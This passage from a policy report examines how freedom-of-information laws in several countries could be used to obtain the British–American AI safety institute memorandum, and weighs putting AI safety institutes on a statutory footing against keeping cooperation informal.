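Freedom-of-information laws let outsiders request documents without proving they were harmed. Because these laws also protect personal data, requests seldom yield a named person's transcript, but they can yield agreements, minutes and statistics. The journalist Todd Feathers asked NIST in April 2024 for the minutes of its AI consortium and received documents in an interim response (Feathers (2024), in *AISIC meeting minutes and agendas*).

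The laws differ in how they treat a document that a foreign government supplied in confidence.

| Law | Who can ask | Rule for a partner's confidential document |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Anyone | The institute may withhold it if the public interest favours secrecy |
| United States | Almost anyone, including foreigners | The agency may withhold it if it is properly classified or another exemption applies |
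| Canada | Citizens, permanent residents and anyone in Canada | The institution must withhold it unless the supplier agrees or has made it public |
| Australia | Anyone | The department may withhold it without weighing the public interest |
| EU | EU citizens and residents | The institution must withhold it if release would harm international relations |

The British–American memorandum of April 2024 is a good test of these routes. In January 2026, the UK government's page still had only a note that "summarises key elements" of the text, and it had not been updated since 2 April 2024. The governments may have released the full text on request, but they had not added it to that page.

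Someone in Britain could request the memorandum between the British and American institutes from the Cabinet Office, which took over responsibility for the British institute. The office might argue that release would damage relations with Washington. The requester could answer that cooperation survived when the two governments published their wider technology memorandum in full in 2025, and could propose removing any sensitive passages. If the office still refused, the requester could complain to the information regulator and then appeal to a tribunal. An American could request the memorandum from NIST, and one letter from a senior member of a foreign affairs committee could bring it under the Case-Zablocki Act.

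The agreement's full text might show whether the two institutes agreed to "share model access", as the British institute announced, and whether the safeguards for personal data are binding. Without it, outsiders would struggle to assess even a regulator's published finding that the institutes had kept to the agreement.

### The case for a statute, and for staying informal

The House of Commons committee that called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in November 2026 was mainly concerned with access to models. A statute would also help with oversight, because courts could judge a disclosure against the purposes Parliament had given the institute instead of against a department's general powers. The statute could also name the bodies that may receive a transcript and require the institute to publish its agreements.

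Supporters of the American institute have stressed continuity. The institute began with an executive order. In late 2024 SIIA, a trade association for software and information companies, noted that Donald Trump had promised to repeal that order and that bills to establish the institute in law had not passed. The institute survived with new names and tasks, and the House Science Committee's bill of June 2026 would give it a firmer basis. Members of Congress have also proposed broader laws. The U.S. House of Representatives' *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), by Ted Lieu, begins with standards, testing and evaluations, while Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan's discussion draft from June begins with the governance of frontier AI (U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026)).

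*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) goes well beyond a legal basis for voluntary testing. It proposes that regulators could eventually use institutes' tests to decide whether a developer may release a model. The International Network would grow into an agency that monitored national regimes, and trials of inspections would follow. Countries that did not comply could lose access to advanced chips. That threat would supply the leverage that mutual audit lacks, but only if the chip-exporting countries agreed to use it. The United States, in return, might not accept inspection of its own institute.

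Governments have practical reasons to prefer informal agreements. In 2025 the United States told the UN's International Law Commission that non-binding instruments let it cooperate "with minimal procedural or other requirements". A former White House and State Department science official told AIP that the deals with Japan and South Korea resembled earlier administrations' non-binding documents on scientific cooperation.

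The other main argument is that if a new law let an institute compel disclosure from developers and pass on what it obtained, some developers might give it only what the law required. According to the consultancy FGS Global (2026), the voluntary framework in the American executive order of June 2026 was a compromise between security officials who wanted mandatory reviews and colleagues who wanted faster development. The head of the Korean institute prefers to present it as a guide to companies rather than a regulator. But Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the British institute when access was voluntary, so developers' goodwill is not a dependable substitute for a legal right.

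A statute could also weaken privacy protection. Parliament might empower the institute to share information with any foreign body "for AI safety", overriding the duties of confidence that restrain it now. Whether a statute improves on the common-law power depends on how narrowly Parliament defines the recipients and purposes.

The argument about developers' goodwill applies mainly to compulsory access, which a legislature can leave out of a statute. A short British act could define the institute's functions, allow disclosure to named partners for checking evaluations, and require ministers to lay before Parliament any agreement that permits the exchange of personal data. A committee with security clearance could read any part of an agreement that had to stay secret. Developers would still decide whether to submit their models, and could read the disclosure rules first.
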